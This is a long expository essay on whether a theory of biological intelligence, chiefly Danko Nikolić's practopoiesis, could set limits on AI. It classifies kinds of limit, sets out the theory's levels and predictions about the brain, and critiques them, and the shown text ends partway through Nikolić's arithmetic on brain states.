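# Whether a theory of biological intelligence could set limits on artificial intelligence

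## Identifying what kind of limit is being claimed

Biological intelligence is the ability of animals, including people, to perceive, learn, decide and solve problems. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the same kinds of thing. The two fields have exchanged ideas since the 1950s. For example, the artificial neural network, the type of program behind most present AI, takes its name and rough plan from the brain's nerve cells. Some researchers argue that a general account of how brains come to be intelligent would also settle what machines can and cannot do.

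In January 2016, the neuroscientist Danko Nikolić argued in *AI-Kindergarten* that opinions about the future of AI differ so much largely because researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence. Such a theory would explain what intelligence is, what it takes to build it, and where its limits lie. He compared the brain sciences with chemistry in the age of alchemy. Alchemists could reproduce many striking phenomena, but they had no overall understanding of them, so they could not work out what a substance was, how to make a new one, or which transformations were impossible. Such ignorance leads to both impossible promises and groundless fears, and Nikolić saw both around AI.

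The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that ruling out one method of doing something does not rule out doing it another way. Chemists eventually explained that alchemists could not turn lead into gold because chemical reactions rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei. That rules out making gold by chemistry, but physicists have since made minute amounts of it from other metals in particle accelerators, at enormous expense.

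Neuroscience still lacks the theory that Nikolić wanted. Roland (2023), in *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains*, judged that researchers understand the cell biology of brains fairly well but have not yet produced a theory of how brains work. The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* describes a map that groups the field's papers into 175 clusters, none of which forms around a theoretical framework. Nikolić's own candidate is practopoiesis, which holds that living things adapt at several levels, with each level building the one above it. He draws several limits on AI from it, and they are of more than one kind.

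### Weights, learning rules and inductive bias

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "car", by passing numbers through many simple units. Each connection between units has an adjustable number, called its weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned. A learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights in response to experience. A typical rule adjusts every weight slightly after each wrong answer, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Nikolić points out that in AI the weights, which he calls the "box", take up a great deal of memory, while the learning rule fits into a few equations. He thinks a truly intelligent system would reverse this, with most of its knowledge in its learning rules.

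A learner's inductive biases are the assumptions that decide which conclusion it draws when its data allow several. Suppose two programs see that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, and are asked what goes with 10. One that assumes a straight line answers 20, while one that copies the nearest example answers 6. The three examples don't favour either answer. Dileep George, of the AI company Vicarious, thinks engineers have most to learn from the brain's inductive biases. George (2019) argues in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* that evolution found, by trial and error, a set of biases specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to keep it versatile.

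### Four kinds of limit

"AI cannot do this" can mean several quite different things, and different evidence bears on each.

A strict limit is a claim that no computer program of any design or size could do a particular task. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same style of proof to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. If the models and questions are numbered, and the correct answer to question *n* is defined to differ from the answer model *n* gives, then every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, whatever its architecture or training.

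Only a mistake in the proof could refute a result like this, so the useful question is whether anyone needs the task that the proof rules out. The question that the system can't answer may be one that no user would ask. The proof also applies to any person whose answers a computer could in principle reproduce, so it doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected several dozen impossibility results and found that some were too specific or rested on unstated assumptions that narrowed their use.

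A design limit is a claim that no system lacking a certain component or organisation could do something. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest neural network, the single-layer perceptron, cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof is short. The network multiplies its inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. To get all four cases right it needs

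$$b \le 0, \quad w_1 + b > 0, \quad w_2 + b > 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the first and the last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. No weights can satisfy both. But Minsky and Papert supposed that all neural networks shared the problem, and according to *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019), this nearly halted research for almost two decades. One extra layer of units removes the difficulty, and in the 1980s researchers showed how to train networks that had such layers. The theorem was still true, but it didn't apply to those networks. To refute a design limit, someone has to build a system that does the task without the component said to be necessary. Succeeding with the component doesn't refute the limit, which applies only to systems that lack it.

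A resource limit means that a task is possible but needs too much data, computing, energy or money. For decades, programmers knew how to make a computer search through possible chess moves, but computers were too slow to search enough of them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Čevora reckons that an average smartphone now has about as much computing power. Cheaper hardware or a better method can overcome a resource limit. Deep Blue succeeded partly because it skipped unpromising lines of play. Anyone claiming a resource limit should therefore give a date and the resources assumed.

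A growth limit restricts how fast, or by what means, an intelligent system can become more intelligent. Nikolić holds that intelligence cannot "bootstrap", meaning raise its own level without new learning from its environment. A system that became measurably better at new tasks while taking in nothing new from outside would be evidence against this claim, though whether a system met that condition would depend largely on what counts as outside.

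Nikolić moves between these kinds of limit without saying so. The title of a 2017 paper that he lists on his *AI-Kindergarten* page begins "Why deep neural nets cannot ever match biological intelligence", which sounds like a strict limit, but ends "and what to do about it", which shows that it is a design limit. In *To create a strong AI, we'll have to create a gigantic AI-kindergarten* (2015), Nikolić says that existing systems are not adaptive enough, which is again a design limit, and adds that a machine would have to accumulate a huge amount of knowledge, which is a matter of cost. In a later interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he still wants to add one more adaptive level to present AI. He has never needed a strict limit, because he wants to build strong AI.

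### From one way to every way

A description of how brains recognise cars shows one mechanism that is sufficient for the task. To set a limit on machines, a theory must also show that the mechanism is necessary, meaning that anything that recognises cars as well as a brain does must use it or an equivalent. More detail about brains will not show this, because the claim is about systems that are not brains.

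Birds flap their wings and aeroplanes do not, so it would be a mistake to conclude from birds that flight requires flapping. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes the mistake obvious by reversing it, since nobody should conclude that birds run on jet fuel because engineers can build jets but not birds. George fairly replies that a flight researcher who ignores birds and tries only to get objects through the air may end up with a catapult, which is useful but does not fly. Birds therefore helped to show what flying was, and George adds that people watching eagles soar were the first to see that flight was possible without flapping.

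Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental states. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as a rare case of wide agreement among analytic philosophers. Much of that agreement rests on thought experiments about aliens and robots, so it is weak evidence about what engineers can achieve. It still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that only one kind of physical system can have a given mental state.

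Some premises apply to every way of producing intelligence. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Any brain or machine that learns well on real problems must therefore have an inductive bias suited to those problems, but it does not follow that a machine needs the same bias as a brain.

The most promising attempt at a stronger premise is *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), which starts from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to do it. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for layered networks. If two networks without redundant units solve the same hard task, and a linear formula converts the activity of one network's final layer into the activity of the other's, then the match spreads backwards layer by layer until single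 units in one network correspond to single units in the other. The exceptions have zero probability for randomly chosen weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable.

They name two assumptions that still need checking: that real brains and networks are minimal in this sense, and that learning does not lead them to the exceptional cases. The theorem would not apply to a large AI model with more units than it needs. It is also hard to use in support of Nikolić's claim, which is about how systems adapt, because the theorem concerns what the units end up representing. Two networks could learn in quite different ways and still match unit for unit.

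Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that there is one best solution for systems to converge on. Biologists use "Umwelt" to mean the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. On their account, two systems come to resemble each other where they share constraints, such as senses, goals and data, and differ elsewhere for good reasons. A bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not see as a human does. Similarly, image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

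Brain scans give the sceptics some support. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people who watched short video clips. On the usual measures of similarity to the brain, models with very different designs and training scored about equally well, near the top. A harder test used the pattern of similarity between each region of the visual brain and all the other regions, which is stable from person to person. Even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce this pattern. The study covered only ten people and one sense, so it does not settle the matter, and Yamins and Nayebi could answer that these models are not minimal or that their tasks are too easy. But the models do see, and they do it without the organisation that the scans show in people. For now, the premise about every way is an open research question and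 cannot be assumed.

### Carnot's limit on heat engines

In one case from physics, someone found the premise. Steam engines were already old by 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that attempts to improve them still went forward "almost by chance". James Watt's patent for the separate condenser dates from 1769, according to the English edition of Yoshitaka Yamamoto's history of thermal science. In *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, Carnot asked whether the improvements had "an assignable limit" or could go on indefinitely, and he looked for principles that would hold for "all imaginable heat-engines".

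A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In modern terms, the largest share that it can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with both temperatures in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero. For a furnace at 600 K and surroundings at 300 K, the share is 1 − 300/600, or one half. Of every 1,000 joules of heat that leave the furnace, at most 500 become work, however good the engineering.

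Carnot's argument runs by contradiction. It starts with an ideal engine that reaches the limit and can also run backwards. In reverse, this engine uses 500 joules of work to draw 500 joules of heat from the surroundings, and it delivers 1,000 joules to the furnace. A better engine might get 600 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat and discard only 400. Using 500 of those 600 joules to drive the ideal engine in reverse would return 1,000 joules to the furnace and take 500 from the surroundings, which had gained only 400. This would leave 100 joules of work over, and the pair of engines could repeat the cycle for ever without burning any fuel. Carnot regarded that as perpetual motion and rejected it, so the better engine cannot exist.

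This argument assumes only that a machine takes in heat at one temperature and gives it out at another, and that perpetual motion is impossible. It does not depend on steam, boilers or pistons, so it also covers diesel engines and gas turbines, which nobody had running in 1824. It does not cover waterwheels, which Carnot set aside at the start because they do not run on heat.

Carnot also wrongly believed that heat was a fluid, "caloric", that passed through the engine without being used up. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'*, explains that the proof survives this error, and that the formula required the principle of energy conservation and the absolute temperature scale, both developed after Carnot's death. A brain theorist could likewise be right about a limit even if they were mistaken about neurons.

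Nikolić compares an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly makes itself smarter and smarter, to a perpetual-motion machine, and George makes the same comparison for an arbitrarily powerful intelligence. Carnot's strongest argument also relied on perpetual motion being impossible, but physicists already accepted that, and his successors could measure heat and work in joules. Intelligence researchers have not agreed on any comparable impossibility, and they have no unit for measuring intelligence.

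### The trouble with "human level"

People usually offer "human level" in place of a unit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object that this standard is shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people rate a skill lower once a machine has it, as they did with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. For any formula that yields an overall score, there is another, about as plausible, that yields a very different score. It is arguably unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, so choosing humans as the standard favours whatever our species happens to do well.

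Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. By this definition, intelligence has a vast number of dimensions, because there are so many kinds of goal and environment. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", excellent at some tasks and inept at others in combinations that no person shows. If so, neither a single absurd mistake nor a high IQ test score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

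Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history but plays far worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. On their view, people are bad at chess, and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest. They argue that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

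Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, and that within those bounds they can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of limit. Hassabis and Musk deny that brains face any strict limit short of what is computable, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe a limit imposed by finite resources.

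Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how fast a system learns new and useful tasks, though they leave "useful" undefined. George, too, called "human-level performance" meaningless as AI researchers reported it. His team found that just changing the brightness of the picture badly hurt a program that had reached "human level" at the video game Breakout. He would reserve the phrase for tests in which a system learns from few examples, copes with conditions unlike its training, and handles new tasks.

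This matters for limits because a claim in George's style can be proven false. For example, "No system without this component can learn this task from ten examples" is false as soon as one does. Someone who claims instead that no system without the component can reach human level can defend that claim against almost any result, since they can always point to something the machine still does badly.

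### What to check

Four checks will sort out most claims that brain science limits AI, practopoiesis included.

1. Premises. Which statements about brains does the argument need, and have experiments borne them out? At least one premise must also cover systems that are not brains. If there is none, the argument describes one way of being intelligent and cannot yield a limit.
2. Derivation. Does the limit follow once someone writes the steps down and puts numbers in, as one can with Carnot's engines? Watch for a conclusion about "human level" where the premises contain nothing that measures it.
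3. Scope. Which machines lack the component in question? Minsky and Papert had a sound theorem and misjudged this.
4. Predictions. What should the machines within that scope fail to do, after how much training, and at what cost? A single success can sink a design limit. A failure counts for much less, because the machine may have been too small, or badly trained, or short of data.

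## Setting out the theory: how practopoiesis explains intelligence

Nervous systems have two well-known ways of adjusting to the world. Neurons respond to sensory input within a fraction of a second, and experience gradually changes the connections between neurons, a process called plasticity. Most theories of the brain try to explain the mind with these two processes. In *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić (2015) argued that they are not enough and that there must be a third process, faster than plasticity but slower than the firing of neurons.

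The name combines the Greek words for action and making, so it means "creation of actions". The theory belongs to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, and borrows two of its theorems. The law of requisite variety concerns how many states a controller needs, and the good regulator theorem concerns whether a controller must be a model of what it controls. Cybernetics describes control without regard to what the controller is made of. On a page of his website also titled *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić gives this as the reason the theory should apply to AI as much as to brains.

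### What makes a system adaptive

For Nikolić, a system can learn to control its surroundings only if it has three properties.

According to practopoiesis, an adaptive system must consist of units that monitor and act. Each unit detects a need for action, acts, and then checks the effect. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, turns on the heating and reads the temperature again. Neurons are such units, and so is the machinery inside each cell that switches genes on and off. Nikolić prefers to speak of these units rather than stored information because information is useless without something that can read it, and a unit that monitors and acts serves as both memory and reader.

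The units must also form a hierarchy in which lower ones build, adjust and maintain higher ones. Once built, the higher units can run for a while on their own. For instance, gene machinery builds neurons, not the other way around.

Lastly, each level needs its own feedback from the environment. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, neurons in the reflex detect that the muscle has stretched and make it contract at once. The gene machinery that built the reflex depends on a different kind of feedback from the environment. If a lower level receives signals only from inside the system, Nikolić does not count it as a separate level.

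This condition is strict, so a brain can have billions of units but only a handful of levels. Neuroscientists often describe vision as a hierarchy from the eye through a series of brain areas, but neurons in those areas influence one another in both directions, so Nikolić places them all on one level. The many chemical steps from a gene to a protein also count as one level, because once they start they end in the same protein whatever happens outside. He even doubts that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession, is enough for an extra level, because the relative timing of two neurons gives the cell little information about whether the animal's behaviour worked.

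Lower levels of an organism change higher ones from within, and the effects return to the lower levels through the outside world. An animal short of some nutrient may switch on certain genes that change its nervous system, and so change where it looks for food. If it finds the nutrient, the genes switch off again. Nikolić calls the signal that starts such a loop "downward pressure for adjustment". It arises only when the higher levels have failed to make a needed correction.

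### Why "lower" means more general

Nikolić's hierarchy is nearly the reverse of most, in which the top makes the decisions. He ranks the combined work of all a company's employees above its chief executive, who has the most power, because that work is the more organised product and depends on the executive's guidance. He likewise ranks behaviour above genes.

Lower levels hold more general knowledge. "Knowledge" in this theory need not involve awareness or language. It means that a component is suitably adjusted to its environment, so that it acts at the right time and in the right way. Nikolić illustrates the difference between general and specific knowledge with a thermostat that follows the formula

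$$\text{output} = \frac{\text{target} - \text{input}}{3}.$$

The formula is general because it gives an answer for any temperature. If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 35, the output is (20 − 35)/3 = −5, which is specific knowledge about what to do at that moment. The thermostat produces this specific knowledge from the general formula by operating.

The levels of an animal are related in the same way. Its genes reflect the environments its ancestors met over a very long time, and its body reflects the one environment in which it grew up. The wiring of its nervous system determines how it responds to a range of sights and sounds, and the electrical activity in that wiring reflects what is happening at the moment.

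General knowledge takes a long time to acquire, so passing events must not overwrite it. Nikolić calls this protection knowledge shielding. One hot afternoon should not change the thermostat's formula, and a cold night should not rewrite an animal's genome to produce thicker fur when the animal could look for shelter. Without shielding in the nervous system, a person might forget how to walk while swimming. Nikolić applies the same idea to the dispute between Darwin and Lamarck. If a giraffe could pass its stretched neck straight to its offspring, as Lamarck supposed, a species could also lose what it had acquired about avoiding a predator after a generation or two without that predator. Biologists know that cells shield their genes by letting information pass from DNA to proteins but not back, but they know much less about how brains shield memories.

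### From a book to an evolving species

In a traverse, a system uses general knowledge to produce more specific knowledge, guided by feedback from its environment. The thermostat's step from formula to output is one traverse. Nikolić labels systems by their number of traverses, from T0 upwards. A system always has one more level of knowledge than it has traverses.

Traverses reduce how much a system has to store. A system can keep a few general rules and work out each response when it is needed, instead of storing a separate response for every situation it might meet. An artificial neural network, for example, can learn a vast number of input–output functions from one short set of learning rules. In cybernetics, a system's variety is the number of states it can take, and Nikolić says that each extra traverse brings "variety relief".

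A T0 system does nothing by itself. A book, a bone and a knife are T0 when they serve as parts of a larger adaptive system. A book may hold far more information than a thermostat, but it cannot rewrite itself or act on anything, so Nikolić rates the thermostat as more adaptive.

A T1 system controls its environment by rules that it cannot change. Besides the thermostat, Nikolić's examples include the stretch reflex and the regulation of blood sugar. A huge neural network connected to sensors and motors is also T1 if its connections are fixed. T1 systems perform a kind of deduction, because they apply a general rule to a particular case. In principle, a T1 system could contain a response to every event, but Nikolić thinks that a person could meet easily more situations than there are atoms in the universe, so no physical T1 system could store responses to them all.

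A T2 system can also change its own rules. With a thermometer, a heating pad, a few other parts and suitable learning rules, it might invent the thermostat. This resembles induction, which derives a general rule from particular cases. In a nervous system, plasticity provides the extra traverse. Nikolić sketches a learning rule in which a neuron keeps a connection if the input that made it fire disappears soon afterward, as happens when a reflex pulls a limb away from something painful. If the input persists, the neuron drops the connection and tries another. If the muscles tire, the same rule could strengthen the connection until the reflex works properly again.

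A T2 system can hold only one set of rules at a time. When the situation changes, it has to learn new rules and loses the old ones. Neural network researchers call this catastrophic interference. They can reduce it by mixing examples from all the situations during training, but Nikolić points out that real life doesn't present situations mixed in this way.

A T3 system stores what it has learned about many situations and quickly restores whichever part it needs. This requires a traverse between learning and behaviour, and Nikolić maintains that both people and other animals have one. A hedgehog that leaves its shelter, crosses open ground and enters a wood needs different expectations every few steps, and he thinks all animals with nervous systems need this kind of flexibility. In his view, people surpass other species because their larger brain areas add variety, not because they have a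 traverse that other animals lack.

A species of T3 individuals is a T4 system, because natural selection adds a traverse beneath the three that operate within a lifetime. Evolution works from the most general knowledge in the scheme, that small random changes are good for a species. Nikolić knows of no significant T5 system, but he imagines that one might arise if people had to leave Earth and survive elsewhere through technology while natural selection adapted them to their new conditions.

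The thermostat can show what each traverse adds. Suppose it controls the heating in a hall that is empty by day and crowded in the evening, when the audience also gives off heat. Dividing by 3 works well in the empty hall, but the crowded hall needs a gentler response, so dividing by 6 is better. A T1 thermostat would always divide by 3. A T2 thermostat would slowly adjust the number every evening and back again every morning. A T3 thermostat would have learned both numbers and would pick the right one after a few readings. If the hall became a bakery and neither number worked, the T3 thermostat would learn a third.

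In symbols, a system that senses $s$ and does $a$ might work like this:

$$a = f_{\theta}(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow g_{\varphi}(\theta, e_1), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow h_{\psi}(\varphi, e_2).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the rules in force, $\varphi$ for the long-term knowledge that determines how those rules change, and $\psi$ for the learning rules the system starts with. The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are feedback from the environment. A T1 system has only the first formula, with $\theta$ fixed. A T2 system has the first two, with $\varphi$ fixed. A T3 system has all three, and it can reset $\theta$ within about a second while $\varphi$ changes slowly. On his website, Nikolić similarly compares a mental operation to changing the parameters of a set of equations rather than simply running them.

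### Anapoiesis and the card-sorting test

Nikolić calls the middle traverse of a T3 system anapoiesis, from the Greek for "again" and "making", because it recreates knowledge that the system once used. He illustrates it with the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which psychologists use to assess how flexibly patients can change their behaviour.

The participant has a deck of cards that vary in the colour, shape and number of the figures on them. Four reference cards lie on the table, usually showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant has to match each card from the deck to a reference card, and hears only "correct" or "wrong". Nobody explains the rule, and it changes from time to time without warning.

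The participant might draw a card with three red stars. It matches the triangle by colour, the green stars by shape, and the crosses by number. Anapoiesis would then proceed as follows.

1. The colour rule is in force. The participant puts the card with the red triangle and hears "correct", so nothing needs to change.
2. The experimenter switches to shape. On the next card the participant matches by colour again and hears "wrong". This creates pressure for adjustment.
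3. The pressure reaches the participant's long-term knowledge, which contains all three rules. One of them, say number, replaces colour as the rule in force. At this stage it is only a guess.
4. The participant tests the guess on the next card. If the answer is "wrong" again, the process repeats and brings up shape. "Correct" removes the pressure, and the new rule stays.

The participant has only switched from one known rule to another, since everyone already knows how to match colours or shapes. Nikolić therefore says that two traverses are enough for the ordinary test, one to select the rule and one to apply it. Researchers had already built neural networks that matched human performance on it. Programmers either wrote in the rules by hand or trained the network on them beforehand. In both cases people supplied the rules that a lower traverse would otherwise have had to find.

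Nikolić then imagines a harder version with unfamiliar rules. A red card might belong with the green reference card, or a card with three figures might belong with a square. Re-pairing the four colours gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rules, including the familiar "same colour". If a rule can match each of the 64 different cards to any of the four reference cards, there are $4^{64}$ possible rules, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, which is too many for any programmer to write in beforehand.

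In the harder test, the participant first tries the familiar rules, and each of them fails. The pressure to adjust then reaches the lowest level, the learning rules, which change long-term knowledge. This is slow and takes many errors. But once the participant has learned, say, that red goes with green, the new rule is stored with the familiar ones. If the experimenter drops it and brings it back later, the participant can restore it after a hint or two, whereas a T2 system would have to learn it again.

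Nikolić numbers the levels of a T3 system downwards from the top:

| Level | In the mind | In the card test |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Present neural activity and behaviour | Placing this card |
| Top − 1 | Knowledge in force for the present situation | "Match by colour" |
| Top − 2 | Long-term knowledge | All the rules the participant has learned |
| Top − 3 | Learning rules, which come from the genes | The means of finding new rules |

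Learning leads from top − 3 to top − 2, anapoiesis from top − 2 to top − 1, and behaviour from top − 1 to the top. Nikolić calls the store of long-term knowledge at top − 2 the ideatheca, meaning a place for concepts.

Guessing a rule and then checking it is what logicians call abduction, or reasoning to the best available explanation. Nikolić thinks a T2 system can do this too, if someone has already given it enough hypotheses. Only a T3 system can add more hypotheses when all its guesses fail. He suggests that recognising an object, directing attention, recalling a fact and reaching a decision all result from anapoiesis. Someone driving in an unfamiliar city, for instance, applies general knowledge about traffic to a junction they have never seen.

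Learning is normally slower than thought, so in a T2 brain the one remaining traverse has to handle both thinking and behavior. In a T3 brain they are separate. The network of neurons produces behavior by carrying signals from the senses to the muscles, and a thought is a quick change to that network, which Nikolić calls "an adaptation."

### The two limits in the theory

Nikolić holds that the kinds of specific knowledge a system can acquire are "limited by the general knowledge that a system begins its life with". He identifies this general knowledge with inductive bias. In people it comes from the genes, so he concludes that every skill and every memorised fact is a specific form of what the genes provide. Genes don't contain facts such as the capital of Peru, but they do provide the means of learning them. A creature that could not connect names with places would never learn that capital.

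The other limit comes from the number of traverses, and Nikolić calls it the central idea of the theory. A system with a given number of traverses can adapt only so far, "even if the variety of the system is unlimited". Adding neurons, connections or programmed rules increases variety but does not add a traverse. He therefore thinks this design limit may keep a system with too few traverses from having human-like mental abilities, however large it grows.

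More traverses alone do not guarantee intelligence, because a system also needs variety, and that variety must include the right knowledge. A bacterium with a genome of 1.3 megabytes has several traverses, and Nikolić considers it more adaptable than a computer that stores gigabytes, but it is hardly intelligent. A whale has a bigger brain than a person but in many respects behaves less intelligently, which he explains by the content of its knowledge.

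Nikolić applies the second limit to AI through the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers may look intelligent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following programmed rules is not enough for understanding. Nikolić agrees, and classes the rulebook as T1. In his view, a system understands when it has acquired general concepts through its own dealings with the world, and keeps applying them to particular situations and correcting them through feedback. He concludes that strong AI, which would think and understand as people do, is possible only with a T3 system.

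### Predictions about the brain

Everything so far describes levels and processes without saying which parts of the brain carry them out. Nikolić also makes three physiological predictions.

Nikolić predicts that thinking takes place mainly through neural adaptation. In this process, a neuron exposed to an unchanging stimulus typically fires strongly at first and then much less, often after only 100 to 200 milliseconds in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He wanted a mechanism that works within single cells, changes how the network responds, and takes between about a tenth of a second and a second or two, like the mental operations that psychologists time in the laboratory. Neural adaptation meets all three requirements. If he is right, the pattern of adapted and unadapted neurons at any moment corresponds to the object a person recognises or the decision they have made.

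Nikolić rejects the objection that adaptation is simply neuronal fatigue, because a fatigued neuron should fire even less once the stimulus disappears. Instead, neurons often respond to its disappearance as strongly as to its arrival, and in recordings that he and colleagues published in 2009, these later responses carried more information about what the stimulus had been. This is good evidence against simple fatigue, but it does not show that adaptation produces thought. Neurons might carry useful traces of a recent stimulus while other processes make the decisions.

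He also predicts that neurons learn when to adapt. As a person gains knowledge, the way their neurons adapt to familiar stimuli should change, and experimenters should be able to produce such changes. In 2015, Nikolić still listed whether a mechanism for this exists as an open question. A 2021 study by Lazar and colleagues, including Nikolić, who lists it in *About me*, found that visual exposure improved how the primary visual cortex encodes stimuli and made the encoding more persistent. So experience can change how neurons respond after a stimulus, which fits his prediction. But ordinary changes in the connections between neurons could also have this effect, so the result does not favour his theory over its rivals.

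Last, Nikolić predicts that long-term knowledge does not reside mainly in synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. Most neuroscientists think it does. He reasons that synapses belong to the network that carries out behaviour, at top − 1, and so cannot also be the store of knowledge at top − 2. He adds that synapses do not seem stable enough to preserve memories for a lifetime. He concludes that the store must be some other structure, then unknown, that determines when each cell adapts and that the network's activity cannot directly alter.

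Only one of these two reasons, the instability of synapses, is independent of the theory. The other assumes that the brain has the levels Nikolić describes, which is the claim in dispute. Nikolić is also inconsistent about where the store, the ideatheca, is located. The caption to his diagram of a T3 system places it in the anatomy of the brain, and elsewhere he treats synaptic connections as part of that anatomy.

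### The 2022 proposal and the state of the evidence

Seven years later, in *Where is the mind within the brain?* (2022), Nikolić proposed that the unknown structure might be the metabotropic receptors and G protein-gated ion channels, which would store our knowledge and skills. The journal *Computational Biology and Chemistry* published the paper in 2023.

Ion channels are pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, which makes the neuron more or less likely to fire. At the fastest synapses, the receptor that detects the chemical signal is itself a channel, and it opens within a few milliseconds. A metabotropic receptor has no pore. When a signalling chemical binds to it, the receptor activates a G protein inside the cell, which can then open separate channels in the membrane. The effect is slower and lasts longer, which suits the pace Nikolić proposes for anapoiesis.

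He proposes that these channels temporarily select a subnetwork of the brain by controlling where signals can pass. In the card test, one pattern of open and closed channels might connect the sight of a red card to the movement towards the red triangle. When the participant hears "wrong", the receptors would change the pattern, and the same card would lead to a different movement without any change to the connections themselves.

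Biologists have long known that these receptors and channels exist and alter the activity of neurons. The new claim is that they store what a person knows. To test it, researchers would have to find changes in the receptors or channels when an animal learns something, and then show that reversing those changes removes the memory even though the synapses stay the same. Nikolić calls the idea a "proposed hypothesis" and hopes it turns out to be correct.

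Few studies have directly tested practopoiesis as a whole. Nikolić's 2015 paper cites many findings in the theory's favour, but most come from psychologists and biologists who were not testing it. One such finding is that people remember the letters IBMFBIKGB more easily than nine random letters, because they recognise three abbreviations. Nikolić takes this as a case of anapoiesis, in which long-term knowledge rebuilds the contents of working memory. The psychologist George Miller had described the effect in 1956 and attributed it to existing knowledge in long-term memory, an explanation that needs no third traverse. The finding fits other theories of memory as well as it fits practopoiesis.

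Nikolić has suggested how to test the theory more directly. In most laboratory studies of perception, the experimenter decides in advance what the animal will see. *Designing Experiments to Uncover Neuron Intelligence*, from the research organisation Sapien Labs, instead recommends closed-loop experiments, in which each action affects what comes next, as turning one's head changes the view. The theory is built on feedback, and a neuron that receives the same input whatever it does cannot show whether it can adjust its behaviour to the result. Nikolić had already devoted a book chapter to such experiments in 2016. His November 2019 post for Sapien Labs, "A First Test of Hierarchical Adaptations", describes a hypothetical experiment on whether the knee-jerk reflex can adapt rapidly to changed circumstances.

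## Checking whether the limit follows: the count of brain states

Practopoiesis contains few numbers, so it can't show how much a system with two traverses can do. In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) tried to supply them by estimating how many situations an adult must tell apart and comparing that with the number of states a brain can take. He concluded that a T2 brain would run out of states and a T3 brain would not. The argument is a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can redo.

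### Nikolić's count

The calculation concerns a brain that has stopped learning. Nikolić's example is the patient H.M., who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still hold a conversation, read and watch a film. Without learning, a T2 system becomes a T1 system, though a well-trained one. Nikolić asks how many different inputs such a system could respond to using only what it has already learned.

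1. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ synapses. Bartol and colleagues had estimated in 2015 that one synapse can store 4.6 bits. From this Nikolić concludes that the brain can produce at most about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ different states.
2. An educated English speaker knows about 15,000 words, which Nikolić divides into 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs, 3,000 adjectives and 750 adverbs. There are 8,250 × 3,000 × 8,250, or about $2 \times 10^{11}$, sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. Putting an adjective before each noun raises the number to about $2 \times 10^{18}$, which is more than the brain's supply of states.
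3. People can keep about four objects in visual working memory. If they know 10,000 kinds of object, that gives $(10^4)^4 = 10^{16}$ combinations, again too many. Each object can also vary in shape, size and colour, which makes the number far larger.
4. A T3 brain still has two traverses when it stops learning. Nikolić gives its long-term knowledge $10^{12}$ states and the network that this knowledge adjusts $10^{10}$ states. He multiplies them to get $10^{22}$.
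5. To reach $10^{22}$ states, a T2 brain would have to grow from 1.5 kilograms to 15 million.

Nikolić concedes that most random sentences, such as "Our insult prices the flame", mean nothing. But people can easily tell two such sentences apart, and he thinks a T2 brain could not.

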